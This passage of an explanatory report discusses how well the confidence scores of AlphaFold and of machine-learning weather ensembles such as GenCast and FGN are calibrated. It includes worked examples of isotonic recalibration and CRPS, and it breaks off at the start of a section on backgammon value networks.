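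Low pLDDT does not measure how much a folded protein moves. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) cites a comparison of pLDDT with B-factors, which crystallographers use to describe how blurred each atom is. In that comparison, pLDDT did not appear to correlate with flexibility.

### High pLDDT for proteins that fold only sometimes

Disordered regions can also get high scores. Alderson, Pritišanac and colleagues ran a disorder predictor over all human proteins and looked up the pLDDT of the 3.5 million residues it classed as disordered (*Systematic identification of conditionally folded intrinsically disordered regions by AlphaFold2*, 2023). Of these, 14.3% scored at least 70 and 4.5% scored at least 90. Mistakes by the disorder predictor are unlikely to explain this, because the share above 70 was even higher, at nearly 30%, in human regions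 that experiments had shown to be disordered.

Many disordered regions that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence fold only under certain conditions, usually when they bind a partner or when the cell attaches a chemical group to them. For example, AlphaFold predicts a long helix in α-synuclein, a protein linked to Parkinson's disease, with high to very high confidence scores (pLDDT). NMR measurements show no stable helix in the free protein, but about a hundred residues form a long helix when it binds to lipid vesicles. Checking the prediction against other software would not have helped much, since three of the four disorder predictors that Alderson and colleagues tried also classed α-synuclein as mostly ordered.

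Whether such a score is too high depends on which structure the user compares the prediction with. For p27, another protein that folds on binding, the predicted structure is within 0.5 Å of the bound one. The prediction is therefore useful for studying the complex, but the same coordinates and pLDDT would badly mislead someone studying free p27.

Sometimes no single state of the protein matches the whole prediction. 4E-BP2 folds into four strands once the cell has attached phosphate groups to it, and AlphaFold's strands match that structure to within 0.35 Å. But the prediction also contains a helix resembling one that 4E-BP2 forms when it lacks those phosphate groups and binds another protein. The two forms do not coexist, so AlphaFold has combined parts of both into a structure that the protein never adopts.

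Alderson and colleagues found that the high-scoring disordered regions vary less between species than other disordered regions do. AlphaFold relies heavily on aligned sequences from related proteins, and a region that evolution has preserved for binding gives it more information to predict from. AlphaFold did not simply copy the shapes of these regions from the archive, because at most 4% of them had a matching sequence there.

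They then tested whether a high pLDDT can identify regions that fold conditionally. They compared about 1,400 known examples with about 500 disordered regions that are not known to fold, and got an AUC of 0.76. The result ranged from 0.63 to 0.93 depending on which database supplied the known examples. A high pLDDT in a disordered region is therefore a useful hint that the region may fold, but it is weak evidence about any one region and does not guarantee that the predicted shape is the bound one. In *How AlphaFold2 Predicts Conditionally Folding Regions Annotated in an Intrinsically Disordered Protein* (2023), Anbo, Sakuma and colleagues sorted regions that fold on binding into those that agree well, moderately or poorly with AlphaFold's models.

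### Three kinds of low-confidence prediction

The predicted coordinates can help show what a low score means. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts residues with a pLDDT below 70 by two properties that software can measure without an experiment. The first is packing, the number of close contacts a residue makes with other parts of the protein. The count excludes contacts within a single helix or sheet, so an isolated helix counts as unpacked. The second is geometry, the number of bond angles and backbone twists that fall outside the range seen in real proteins.

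| Category | Packing | Geometry errors | Typical pLDDT | Use of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-predictive | High | Few | Mostly above 50 | Can be close to the true structure |
| Pseudostructure | Low | Few | Anywhere from 20 to 70 | None, though they resemble helices and strands |
| Barbed wire | Low | Many | Mostly below 50 | None |

A rare fourth category, with high packing and many errors, includes places where the chain passes through itself.

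Barbed wire gets its name from its wide loops with spikes of oxygen atoms. Williams and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold produces it by default where it has made no real prediction. Anyone who looks closely can see that its geometry is impossible. Pseudostructure is easier to mistake for a real prediction, because the AlphaFold Database's viewer draws much of it as ordinary helices. A pLDDT cut-off of 50 removes most barbed wire but can't separate pseudostructure from the rest.

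AlphaFold can be underconfident in near-predictive regions. Two subunits of a human protein complex that starts protein synthesis have low or very low pLDDT over large parts of their structure, yet the predictions align very well with a structure from electron microscopy. It is hard to say how common this is, because few such regions have been solved experimentally. Williams and colleagues found 551 human predictions with a near-predictive stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure covering a significant part of the low-scoring region. Those 35 are also unlikely to be typical, because regions that hold a stable shape are easier to solve. Many of the others may fold only when bound to another molecule. The related sequences available for near-predictive regions resemble those for regions with high pLDDT, which is consistent with both underconfidence and folding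 only when bound.

### Invented structure in AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 builds its coordinates differently, which removes some of the visual warning. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion module, a network trained to predict true atomic positions from positions with random noise added. It learns local details such as bond lengths when there is little noise, and the overall shape when there is a lot. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

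An AlphaFold 3 prediction is one sample from the model's distribution of plausible structures. Its local geometry is sharp even when the predicted positions of the atoms are uncertain. In a disordered region, AlphaFold 3 may therefore produce a compact fold where AlphaFold 2 would have produced loose loops. The developers call this hallucination. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026) defines hallucination by whether the output misrepresents the thing being modelled, not by how far it departs from the training data. Under this definition, a perfect helix in a region that has none is a hallucination, no matter how closely it resembles helices in the training data.

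To reduce the problem, the developers added structures predicted by an earlier AlphaFold version to the training data. Disordered regions in those structures are mostly long, extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to produce similar ones. When it ranks several predictions for the same input, it also gives a higher score to those with more surface exposed to water. Abramson and colleagues report that the added training data greatly reduced the invented structure, but some remains.

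AlphaFold 3's developers report that its confidence head typically marks these invented regions as very low confidence. This is reassuring, but "typically" is their own summary and doesn't specify how often the confidence head misses one. The confidence score matters more than it did in AlphaFold 2, because users may no longer be able to see from the structure that something is wrong. Williams and colleagues think AlphaFold 3 may also give higher scores to regions that were near-predictive in AlphaFold 2, which would correct some of the underconfidence.

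Neither version shows how a protein moves. Cereblon, a human protein that several cancer drugs bind, is open when nothing is attached, and researchers have seen it closed only with a drug-like molecule bound. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form with or without the molecule. Running AlphaFold 3 repeatedly with different random seeds doesn't produce the range of shapes found in solution, so agreement between runs isn't evidence that the protein doesn't move.

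### Crystals and living cells

Most of the structures AlphaFold learned from came from crystals, in which many copies of a protein are packed into a regular lattice. pLDDT estimates agreement with such structures. Biologists have long argued about how well crystals represent proteins in solution and in cells.

NMR provides a check because it measures proteins in solution, and DeepMind excluded NMR structures from AlphaFold 2's training data. When Fowler and Williamson compared AlphaFold's models with the deposited NMR structures, the models were better far more often than they were worse. Fowler and Williamson suggest that the models contain more of the hydrogen bonds that persist in solution.

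If crystals gave a badly distorted picture of folded proteins, a program trained mostly on crystal structures would not do this well. But the comparison measures the accuracy of AlphaFold's models and doesn't test whether pLDDT matched that accuracy. The deposited NMR structures are also models, so AlphaFold can do better than a poorly built one without being right in every detail. Some of the proteins may also have had crystal structures or close relatives in the training set. A study of nine small proteins absent from that set avoids this last problem. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues, AlphaFold's predictions fitted the NMR data almost as well as the experimental structures did, and in some cases better. Results for short peptides were more mixed, and AlphaFold was weaker on those highly exposed to water.

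Cross-linking can test proteins inside cells. Researchers add a chemical that links amino acids that are close together, then cut the proteins into short pieces and identify the linked pairs by mass spectrometry. Each link sets an upper limit on the distance between two amino acids. A predicted structure satisfies the link if it places them within that limit.

Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe two such checks. In human kidney cells, high-confidence AlphaFold models of proteins without an experimental structure satisfied 92% of the links within a chain. Experimental structures satisfied 89 to 99%, so the 8% that the models didn't satisfy aren't necessarily AlphaFold's errors. In the cilia (hair-like projections) of a single-celled organism, *Tetrahymena thermophila*, the models of the 100 proteins with the most data satisfied 86.2% of the links, and 43 of these models satisfied every link.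 Violations tended to fall in low-confidence regions or between domains, so confidence was informative here too.

These results are good evidence that the overall folds are right in cells. They don't confirm the fine detail, because a link can be satisfied even when a side chain points the wrong way or a loop is several ångströms out of place.

Cross-links can also join two different proteins. In a study of *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, predicted complexes with an ipTM above 0.85 violated few links. Between 0.55 and 0.85, violation rates varied widely. So ipTM is useful for ranking complexes, but it doesn't give the chance that a complex scoring 0.7, for example, is right.

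### What ipTM measures

AlphaFold can predict each protein in a complex well and still attach them at the wrong place. pLDDT covers mostly the surroundings of each residue, so users judge the arrangement of chains by ipTM. AlphaFold calculates it from the predicted aligned error, or PAE. For residues $i$ and $j$, $\text{PAE}_{ij}$ is the expected error in the position of $j$, in ångströms, when the predicted and true structures are lined up on $i$. Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, give the formula as

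$$\text{ipTM}=\max_i\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}\frac{1}{1+(\text{PAE}_{ij}/d_0)^2},$$

where $D_i$ is the set of residues in the other chains and $d_0$ is a distance that depends on their length. A predicted error of a third of $d_0$ contributes 0.9 to the sum, an error equal to $d_0$ contributes 0.5, and an error twice as large contributes 0.2. AlphaFold averages these contributions over the other chains and keeps the result for whichever residue $i$ gives the highest average.

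An ipTM of 0.8 is an estimate of structural similarity, not an 80% probability. The ipTM can also be low for reasons unrelated to the interface. For example, a long disordered tail adds many residues with large predicted errors, which lower the average even if the two proteins are correctly docked. Researchers have proposed a variant called ipSAE that counts only pairs of residues with a low PAE.

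Abramson and colleagues call AlphaFold 3's confidence measures "well calibrated with accuracy". Their evidence for ipTM is that interfaces with higher values were more accurate. This report calls that discrimination, and a user cannot infer from it how many of the complexes above a given cut-off are right.

Researchers usually judge whether a predicted interface is right by its DockQ, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches the experimental one. By convention, a DockQ of at least 0.23 is acceptable, 0.49 is medium quality and 0.80 is high quality. Fewer models reach 0.80 than 0.23, so the success rate among models with an ipTM of 0.8 depends on the threshold. An ipTM of 0.8 therefore can't be the probability of success under all three thresholds.

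### Turning ipTM into a probability

Sagadinov and colleagues measured how far off such a reading would be. Their largest test used 62,681 AlphaFold 3 predictions of 1,257 complexes of antibodies bound to their targets (antigens). All the complexes were newer than those used to fit the recalibration. There were about 50 predictions per complex, so the number of independent cases is closer to 1,257.

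They recalibrated ipTM by isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of success. It works as follows:

1. Choose a DockQ threshold and collect predictions whose true structures are known. Mark each one 1 if it reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Sort the predictions by ipTM.
3. Wherever a lower score has a higher success rate than the next score up, merge the two and give both their average. Repeat until the rates never fall as ipTM rises.
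4. For a new prediction, look up its ipTM and read off the rate.

Suppose eight predictions, from lowest to highest ipTM, have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The third is a success followed by two failures, so those three merge into a group with a rate of 1/3. The sixth and seventh merge into a group with a rate of 1/2. The fitted probabilities are then 0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 and 1. This sequence has the lowest Brier score on the eight cases of any sequence that never decreases. The top prediction gets a probability of 100% based on a single success, so values fitted to a small sample can be unreliable.

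For the antibody test, Sagadinov and colleagues fitted a separate map for each DockQ threshold, using 269,105 models of 7,045 older complexes. They report the Brier score and the expected calibration error. To calculate the calibration error, they sort the predictions into ten bands by stated probability and find the gap between the average stated probability and the observed success rate in each band. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

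| DockQ at least | AUC, raw ipTM | Calibration error, raw | Calibration error, recalibrated | Brier score, raw | Brier score, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.927 | 0.146 | 0.028 | 0.121 | 0.093 |
| 0.49 | 0.938 | 0.191 | 0.014 | 0.133 | 0.082 |
| 0.80 | 0.932 | 0.334 | 0.013 | 0.203 | 0.072 |

Raw ipTM ranks the models very well at every threshold, but as a probability of high quality it is off by 33 percentage points on average, mostly from overconfidence. Someone who picks models by ipTM and treats the values as chances of success will expect more good structures than they get, particularly at the strict threshold. Recalibration cuts the average error to 1 to 3 points. It can't improve the ranking, because it never reverses the order of two scores, and the AUC stays within 0.001 of its original value.

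The same method worked on a more general set of 1,922 complexes predicted by AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained for complexes. At the strict threshold, the calibration error fell from 0.443 to 0.012. Sagadinov and colleagues divided the complexes into five groups and tested each group with a map fitted on the other four.

Training a score on DockQ directly doesn't solve the problem, because an estimate of the average DockQ can't also give the chance of passing each of several thresholds. pDockQ2, which was fitted this way, ranked the models in the antibody set slightly better than ipTM did. Read as a probability, it had a calibration error of 0.193 at the lowest threshold and 0.028 at the highest. Sagadinov and colleagues refitted it to antibodies, which reduced the error at the lowest threshold to 0.097 but raised it at the highest to 0.131.

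### Using the map on other complexes

An isotonic map records how often the predictions with each score succeeded in one dataset. Sagadinov and colleagues tested whether such a map carries over to other predictions by applying one fitted on general complexes, unchanged, to 304 protein pairs from the AlphaFold Database with known structures.

| DockQ at least | Calibration error, raw ipTM | Calibration error, old map | Brier score, raw ipTM | Brier score, old map |
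|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.102 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.156 |
| 0.49 | 0.092 | 0.163 | 0.146 | 0.187 |
| 0.80 | 0.309 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 0.112 |

The old map did worse than raw ipTM at the two lower thresholds. It helped at 0.80, where raw ipTM was so far off that even a poorly fitting correction was an improvement. The old map's ranking of these complexes was much more reliable, with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.88. A laboratory could therefore still use ipTM to decide which of them to study first, but it could not trust a success rate calculated from other complexes.

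Fitting a new map on the database complexes themselves solved most of the problem. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted maps on 5 to 90 of the 304 pairs and tested each on the remaining pairs, using 100 random divisions for each sample size. At the strict threshold, even the smallest samples clearly improved on raw ipTM. At the other two thresholds, the new map had a lower calibration error than raw ipTM when fitted on about 30 or more pairs. The Brier score improved more slowly at those two thresholds, probably because a map fitted on so few pairs gives many different scores the same probability and so loses some discrimination.

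Thirty solved structures is a small dataset for machine learning, but each one may have taken months of laboratory work. The structures must also resemble the complexes the user wants to predict, which is hard to arrange for a newly discovered family of proteins.

Even with a well-fitted map, a recalibrated 90% is only the chance that AlphaFold has placed two proteins correctly if they do bind, because all 304 pairs are real complexes. The collection they came from also included 250 pairs of proteins that do not interact, but these have no true interface and so no DockQ. A biologist screening thousands of pairs for unknown interactions also needs the chance that a given pair binds at all, and most pairs in such a screen probably don't.

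## The spread of machine-learning weather ensembles

A weather ensemble's confidence estimate is the spread of its forecasts, whereas AlphaFold attaches a separate confidence score to each structure it predicts.

### Why weather needs many forecasts

Instruments measure only part of the atmosphere, so every forecast starts from an imperfect estimate of current conditions. Small errors in that estimate grow quickly. After a week, two starting states that fit the observations equally well can lead to quite different weather, and a single forecast shows only one of the possibilities.

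Developers usually train single-forecast neural networks to minimise squared error, and the forecast that does this is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass 200 km west or 200 km east of a city, the average track runs straight over the city, where the storm will not go. On a global map, averaging blurs storms and fronts. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, note that such forecasts are especially blurry at long lead times.

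ENS, the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, accounts for uncertainty by running its equations from 50 slightly different starting states. The learned ensembles GenCast and FGN can start every member from the same state and add randomness during the forecast.

### How GenCast and FGN make their members

GenCast uses diffusion, the technique AlphaFold 3 uses to place atoms. At each forecast step, the network refines random noise into a predicted change from the current weather state to the next. Each state has 84 values, such as wind, temperature and humidity at various heights, at every point on a grid with points about 28 km apart. Each forecast in the ensemble is about as sharp as a real weather map.

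DeepMind introduced FGN (functional generative network), which puts the randomness inside the network, in 2025. For each member and each six-hour step, FGN draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network, where they adjust the internal values. In effect, each member comes from a slightly different network. DeepMind also trained four copies from different random starting points, and each copy supplies a quarter of the ensemble.

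The 32 numbers represent uncertainty that exists because the starting state doesn't fully determine the later weather. The differences between the four copies represent uncertainty about the network itself, which learned from limited data. FGN needs only one pass through the network per step, so it can produce a fifteen-day forecast in just under a minute on one of Google's AI chips, compared with about eight minutes for GenCast.

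### The continuous ranked probability score

FGN learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which researchers also use to grade finished ensembles. If $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, then

$$\text{CRPS}=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from a member to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two members. Lower scores are better.

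If three members forecast 19, 20 and 24 °C and the temperature turns out to be 21 °C, they miss by 2, 1 and 3 degrees, so the first term, the average miss, is 2. The second term uses the average difference between members, with each member paired with every member, including itself. Three of the nine pairs differ by 0, and the differences 1, 4 and 5 each occur twice, so the average is 20/9, or 2.22. Subtracting half of this from the first term gives a CRPS of 2 − 1.11 = 0.89 °C.

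A single forecast of 20 °C has no spread, so its CRPS equals its error, 1 °C. The ensemble scores better, even though its members have an average error of 2 °C, because it includes temperatures above 20 °C.

The score also has a close link to the Brier score. If $F(z)$ is the forecast chance that the temperature will be no higher than $z$, the CRPS equals

$$\int\left(F(z)-\mathbf 1[y\le z]\right)^2dz,$$

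where the bracketed indicator is 1 if the temperature was no higher than $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each threshold $z$, the expression inside the integral is the Brier penalty for a yes-or-no forecast. In the example, the penalty is (1/3)² from 19 to 20 °C, (2/3)² from 20 to 21 °C and (1/3)² from 21 to 24 °C, which again adds up to 0.89. Like the Brier score, the CRPS is strictly proper.

Pairing each member with itself makes a small ensemble look narrower than the distribution it came from. A "fair" version of the score leaves out these pairs, so it divides the total of 20 by six instead of nine. The score for the three members is then 2 − 1.67 = 0.33. With 50 members, the second terms of the two versions differ by only 2%.

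During training, FGN produces two members at a time. The fair score is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it equals the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. An extremely wide distribution would score badly, because FGN draws the two members independently and both would often land far from the outcome on the same side.

### Checking the spread

The CRPS combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so an ensemble can score well even when its spread is poor. Forecasters use two other tools to check calibration.

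The spread-skill ratio compares the spread with the actual error. Its name is confusing, because "skill" here means the error of the ensemble mean. For $N$ members, the usual form is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1}{N}}\times\frac{\text{spread}}{\text{root-mean-square error of the mean}},$$

where forecasters average the squared spread over all cases before taking the square root. The correction in front allows for the fact that a mean of few members is itself a little off. In a well-calibrated ensemble the outcome behaves like one more member, and the ratio is 1. A ratio of 0.5 means that the typical error is twice as large as the spread suggests, so the ensemble is overconfident.

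The rank histogram shows where the outcome falls among the members. For each forecast, sort the members from lowest to highest and note which gap the outcome lands in. Three members leave four gaps, counting the two open ends. If the errors and the members both follow bell curves with the same centre, the outcomes fall as follows:

| Spread of the ensemble | Below all members | Between lowest and middle | Between middle and highest | Above all members |
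|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half the correct value | 35% | 15% | 15% | 35% |
| Twice the correct value | 17% | 33% | 33% | 17% |

An overconfident ensemble produces a U-shaped rank histogram because the outcome too often lies outside the range of the members. The effect is stronger in larger ensembles. With 50 members, about 4% of outcomes lie outside the range when the spread is correct, and about 27% do when it is half as large.

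An ensemble can have a flat histogram and still be poorly calibrated, because opposite errors can cancel. Suppose winter temperatures vary around the ensemble mean by 4 °C but the spread is only 2 °C, and in summer the two figures are reversed. If half the forecasts are from each season, the histogram for three members is 26%, 24%, 24% and 26%, which would look flat in most samples, and the spread-skill ratio for the year is exactly 1. But the ensemble is overconfident in winter and underconfident in summer, and anyone who used its spread to find the more predictable season would pick the wrong one. Separate histograms for each season, or for forecasts with wide and narrow spreads, would reveal the problem.

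An ensemble can also produce a flat histogram without using any information about the day's weather. One made from the temperatures on the same date in 50 past years would do so in a stable climate, but it wouldn't help predict whether a particular week will be warm or cold.

### GenCast on the weather of 2019

The published GenCast study compares 50-member ensembles from GenCast and ENS. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS on 97.2% of the 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The earlier preprint by Price and colleagues, which also gave GenCast slightly different starting states, reported 97.4%. The advantage was often largest in the first three to five days, when GenCast's scores for surface weather were 10 to 30% better. The 1,320 results are far from independent, because a model that predicts Tuesday's temperature well will probably predict Wednesday's well too.

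GenCast was about as well calibrated as ENS. Price and colleagues report spread-skill ratios very close to 1 but typically just below it, which indicates very slight overconfidence. The rank histograms tended to be flat.

GenCast's developers tested how much diffusion contributed by building a control model with the same architecture that predicts only the average next state. They made an ensemble from it by adding random disturbances to the starting state. This control was consistently overconfident, with U-shaped histograms and spread-skill ratios well below 1, but its CRPS was better than or competitive with that of ENS on 82% of the targets. A weather model can therefore score as well as the best physics-based ensemble while seriously understating its uncertainty, so GenCast's accuracy alone would not have shown that its spread was right.

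The spread matters most to people who have to act on small probabilities. Preparing for an event is worthwhile when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparation would prevent. If relief supplies for a heatwave cost a twentieth of that loss, a chance above 5% justifies them. Three of 50 ensemble members predicting the heatwave would put the chance at 6%, but an ensemble that is too narrow might have none that predict it. In the preprint's example of such a decision, for a very rare temperature one day ahead, GenCast's forecasts had 1.9 times the value of ENS's, where relying on past frequencies has a value of 0 and perfect forecasts have a value of 1.

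These results are strong evidence of good calibration on average over the globe, but weaker evidence for any one region or type of weather.

### FGN on the weather of 2023

DeepMind developed FGN using 2022 as the trial year, then fixed the design, retrained the model on data up to the end of 2022 and tested it on 2023. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* reports that FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets, by 6.5% on average and up to 18%. Both models produced 56 members. FGN's spread-skill ratio was very close to 1 at all lead times. GenCast's calibration was good but slightly worse than FGN's over the first five to seven days. This comparison used an operational version of GenCast, which was slightly less well calibrated than the version in the 2019 test.

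FGN's training scores each place separately, which could have made its forecasts inconsistent between places. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have a 50% chance of being hit by a storm, and any storm would be large enough to hit both. The chance that both are hit is then 50%. An ensemble that treated the towns as independent would be perfectly calibrated for each one but would give only a 25% chance that both are hit, which would badly mislead an emergency service covering both towns.

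FGN seems to avoid this problem. On averages over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, its CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's. Its developers think this is because FGN has only 32 random inputs, all of which affect the whole globe, so the network can't vary each place independently. The ensemble version of AIFS, the European Centre's machine-learning model, is also trained on a form of CRPS, but its random inputs differ from place to place.

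Each network still needs to be inspected, even when it is trained on a proper score. During development, a copy of FGN produced some unstable forecasts. The developers found the fault by checking how its 2022 forecasts divided variation between large and small scales, and trained a replacement. FGN can also leave faint honeycomb patterns in its maps, particularly for humidity at high altitude.

### Does the reference favour the models?

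The same reanalysis supplied GenCast's training data, the starting conditions for its 2019 forecasts and the data used to score them. A reanalysis comes partly from a physics-based model, so a critic could object that GenCast learned to predict that model's errors as well as the weather. If the reanalysis is too warm over some mountain range, a forecast that has the same bias scores better than one that predicts the true temperature.

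A later comparison answers part of this objection. The 2019 test scored GenCast and ENS against different references, but FGN's developers scored both systems' 2023 forecasts against the European Centre's operational analysis, its best estimate of the current weather. They report that the earlier results held, which rules out the difference in references as the explanation for GenCast's lead. But the operational analysis, like the reanalysis, depends on a physics model, so the comparison can't detect errors that the two share.

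The reference has a larger effect on short-range calibration. Price and colleagues point out that scoring against a single analysis favours ensembles with too little spread at short lead times. At the starting time, an ensemble whose members all match the analysis has zero spread and zero measured error, even though the true state of the atmosphere is uncertain.

Suppose the reanalysis is typically 0.5 °C from the true temperature, and this error is unrelated to the difference between the forecast and the reanalysis. An ensemble has an error against the reanalysis of 0.5 °C after one day and 3 °C after ten, and its spread matches both figures, so its spread-skill ratio is 1 at both times. Its error against the true temperature is about 0.71 °C after one day and 3.04 °C after ten, which lowers the ratio to 0.71 at day one but only to 0.99 at day ten. A spread that is well calibrated against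 the reanalysis is therefore more trustworthy at day ten than at day one.

This bias should have helped GenCast most in the first 36 hours, but GenCast did worst against ENS in that period. Beyond 36 hours, it beat ENS on 99.6% of the targets. If the targets are spread evenly over the thirty lead times, it beat ENS on only about three quarters of those up to 36 hours. The choice of reference therefore can't explain most of GenCast's lead, though it does make the short-range calibration results less convincing.

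The reference data are too poor to use for some quantities. Price and colleagues left rainfall out of their main results because they lacked confidence in the reanalysis data. The headline scores of GenCast and FGN also don't use weather stations as the reference. A farmer who wants the chance of frost in one valley would need to compare past forecasts with readings from a local thermometer and recalibrate new forecasts to match. Users of physics-based ensembles can make the same correction, and it might change which system is better at a given site.

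Tropical cyclones provide a more independent test, because analysts keep a separate record of observed storms. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) used this record to test WeatherNext Cyclones, a version of FGN trained on both weather analyses and nearly 5,000 past storms. For storms in 2023 and 2024, its mean track was off by an average of 230 km at five days, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ENS. GenCast's advantage over ENS thus also holds when forecasts are checked against storm positions that don't come from the reanalysis.

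GenCast's forecasts of cyclone strength hold up less well than its forecasts of cyclone tracks. A grid spacing of 28 km is too coarse to capture a cyclone's strongest winds, so the analyses make storms too weak, and GenCast learned the same bias. An ensemble's spread can therefore be well calibrated against the winds in the analysis while every member falls below the storm's real peak. Alet and colleagues had to correct GenCast's intensities before they could make a fair comparison.

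### Forecasts issued before the storm

GenCast was tested on weather from 2019 and FGN on weather from 2023, in both cases after the weather had happened. DeepMind has published live cyclone forecasts since June 2025, and the US National Hurricane Center compares them with its official forecasts. The table shows average track errors for 2025 from Cangialosi and colleagues, converted to kilometres.

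| Ocean and lead time | Forecasts compared | Official forecast | DeepMind ensemble mean | European Centre's physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 58 | 49 | 70 |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 151 | 123 | 190 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 312 | 321 | 323 |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 51 | 51 | 65 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 97 | 84 | 131 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 207 | 162 | 252 |

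The comparison is fair on timing. A large model finishes its run too late for the forecaster on duty to use, so the center shifts the previous run to match the storm's current position. But the effective sample is smaller than 59, because many of the 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts were for the same few storms.

On storm strength, where the two were roughly level in the Atlantic, human forecasters did better in the eastern Pacific. The official intensity forecast there beat DeepMind's at every lead time, with an average error at three days of 10.5 knots against 12.9. (A knot is about 1.85 km/h.)

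Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center combine several models with their own judgement, and in 2025 they were still learning how to use the AI ones. Wallace Hogsett of the center described that season as one of experimentation in an interview with the National Weather Service. DeepMind's track forecast for Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, was comparable to the official one or slightly better, according to NOAA, the center's parent agency. The official forecast made four days before landfall had a track error of only about 20 km.

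Preliminary figures for 2026 show a larger gap in storm-track accuracy, with DeepMind's five-day forecasts as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10. The two were about equally accurate on intensity. The best intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted blend of models that corrects their known biases.

Hurricane Isaias hit Florida on 9 October 2026. Three days earlier, the main physics-based models had predicted landfall near Louisiana or Mississippi. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports Google's claim that its DeepMind model's prediction at that stage was within 60 km of the actual landfall. But the official forecast was 20 to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's model on the storm's strength, and the director of the hurricane center said that the model had done poorly on the track of another storm, Simon,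 in the eastern Pacific. Journalists tend to report the storms where the new model stood out, so successes like Isaias are a poor guide to its average accuracy.

Forecasters can't easily tell in advance which storm will be the next Simon. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry told KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that nobody knows why these models get a forecast right or wrong. That makes the spread more important, but the center's track comparison uses only the average of DeepMind's members, so it shows that the average is accurate but not whether the spread was the right size.

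Alet and colleagues tested the model's probabilities on storms from 2023 to 2025. They say its intensity forecasts and wind-speed probabilities are, to their knowledge, the best calibrated so far. This only compares the model with other systems, so the remaining error could still be large. An independent check of the published live forecasts would be stronger evidence.

### A fixed cone or a variable spread

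The hurricane center already publishes an uncertainty estimate for tracks, called the forecast cone. The center draws a circle around each predicted position, large enough to contain two thirds of its forecast errors from the previous five years. For the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 176 km at three days and 370 km at five.

The cone should be right about two thirds of the time on average, but its circles are the same size for every storm in an ocean basin, so it doesn't show which storms are harder to predict. In 2025 the official track errors were generally low for Erin, Humberto and Melissa and much larger for Imelda and Fernand. An ensemble could improve on the cone if its spread were reliably wider for storms like Imelda. Testing this would require grouping the forecasts by spread and comparing the errors in each group.

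Changes from one forecast to the next are another clue to whether a system is overconfident. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track jumped around much more than the official one, although its average error was substantially lower. James Franklin, who supplied the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. A jump isn't a sign of overconfidence if the new track lies well within the earlier spread, but repeated swings back and forth suggest that part of each change is noise, which a user could reduce by averaging successive runs.

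Google DeepMind also increased its cyclone ensemble from 50 members in 2025 to 1,000 in 2026, according to its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). More members help users estimate the chance of rare events, such as a storm that strengthens unusually fast. An event with a true chance of 1% has about a 60% chance of not appearing in any of 50 members. With 1,000 members it almost certainly appears, and users can estimate its probability to within a fraction of a percentage point.

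Adding members to an ensemble doesn't correct an error they all share, such as AIFS's bias towards weak storms. In August 2026 the Centre introduced a second machine-learning system that predicts the error in AIFS's intensity forecast and corrects it. Maier-Gerber and colleagues tested the correction on storms from 2025 that were not in its training data, and found the corrected forecasts comparable to those of the leading models. The correction reduced the intensity error to about a third of its original size. So far it works only on AIFS's single forecast, so Local 10 advised caution about weak hurricane forecasts from the AIFS ensembles for the rest of the 2026 season.

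## What a game engine's winning chances mean

An engine's winning chances refer to games between particular players under particular conditions, because the chance that White wins from a given chess position depends on who is playing. A grandmaster will turn an advantage into a win where a club player would let it slip. Estimates that are well calibrated for one group of players can therefore be badly wrong for another, and the same is true of playing conditions.

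### Learning values from finished games

A value network takes a position and estimates the result of the game. It usually learns from self-play, in which the program plays both sides of many games. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes an early success of this method in backgammon. His network began with random weights, so its first games were terrible and could last thousands of moves. After each move, the training rule shifted the network's earlier estimates slightly towards its newest one:

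$$\Delta w=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

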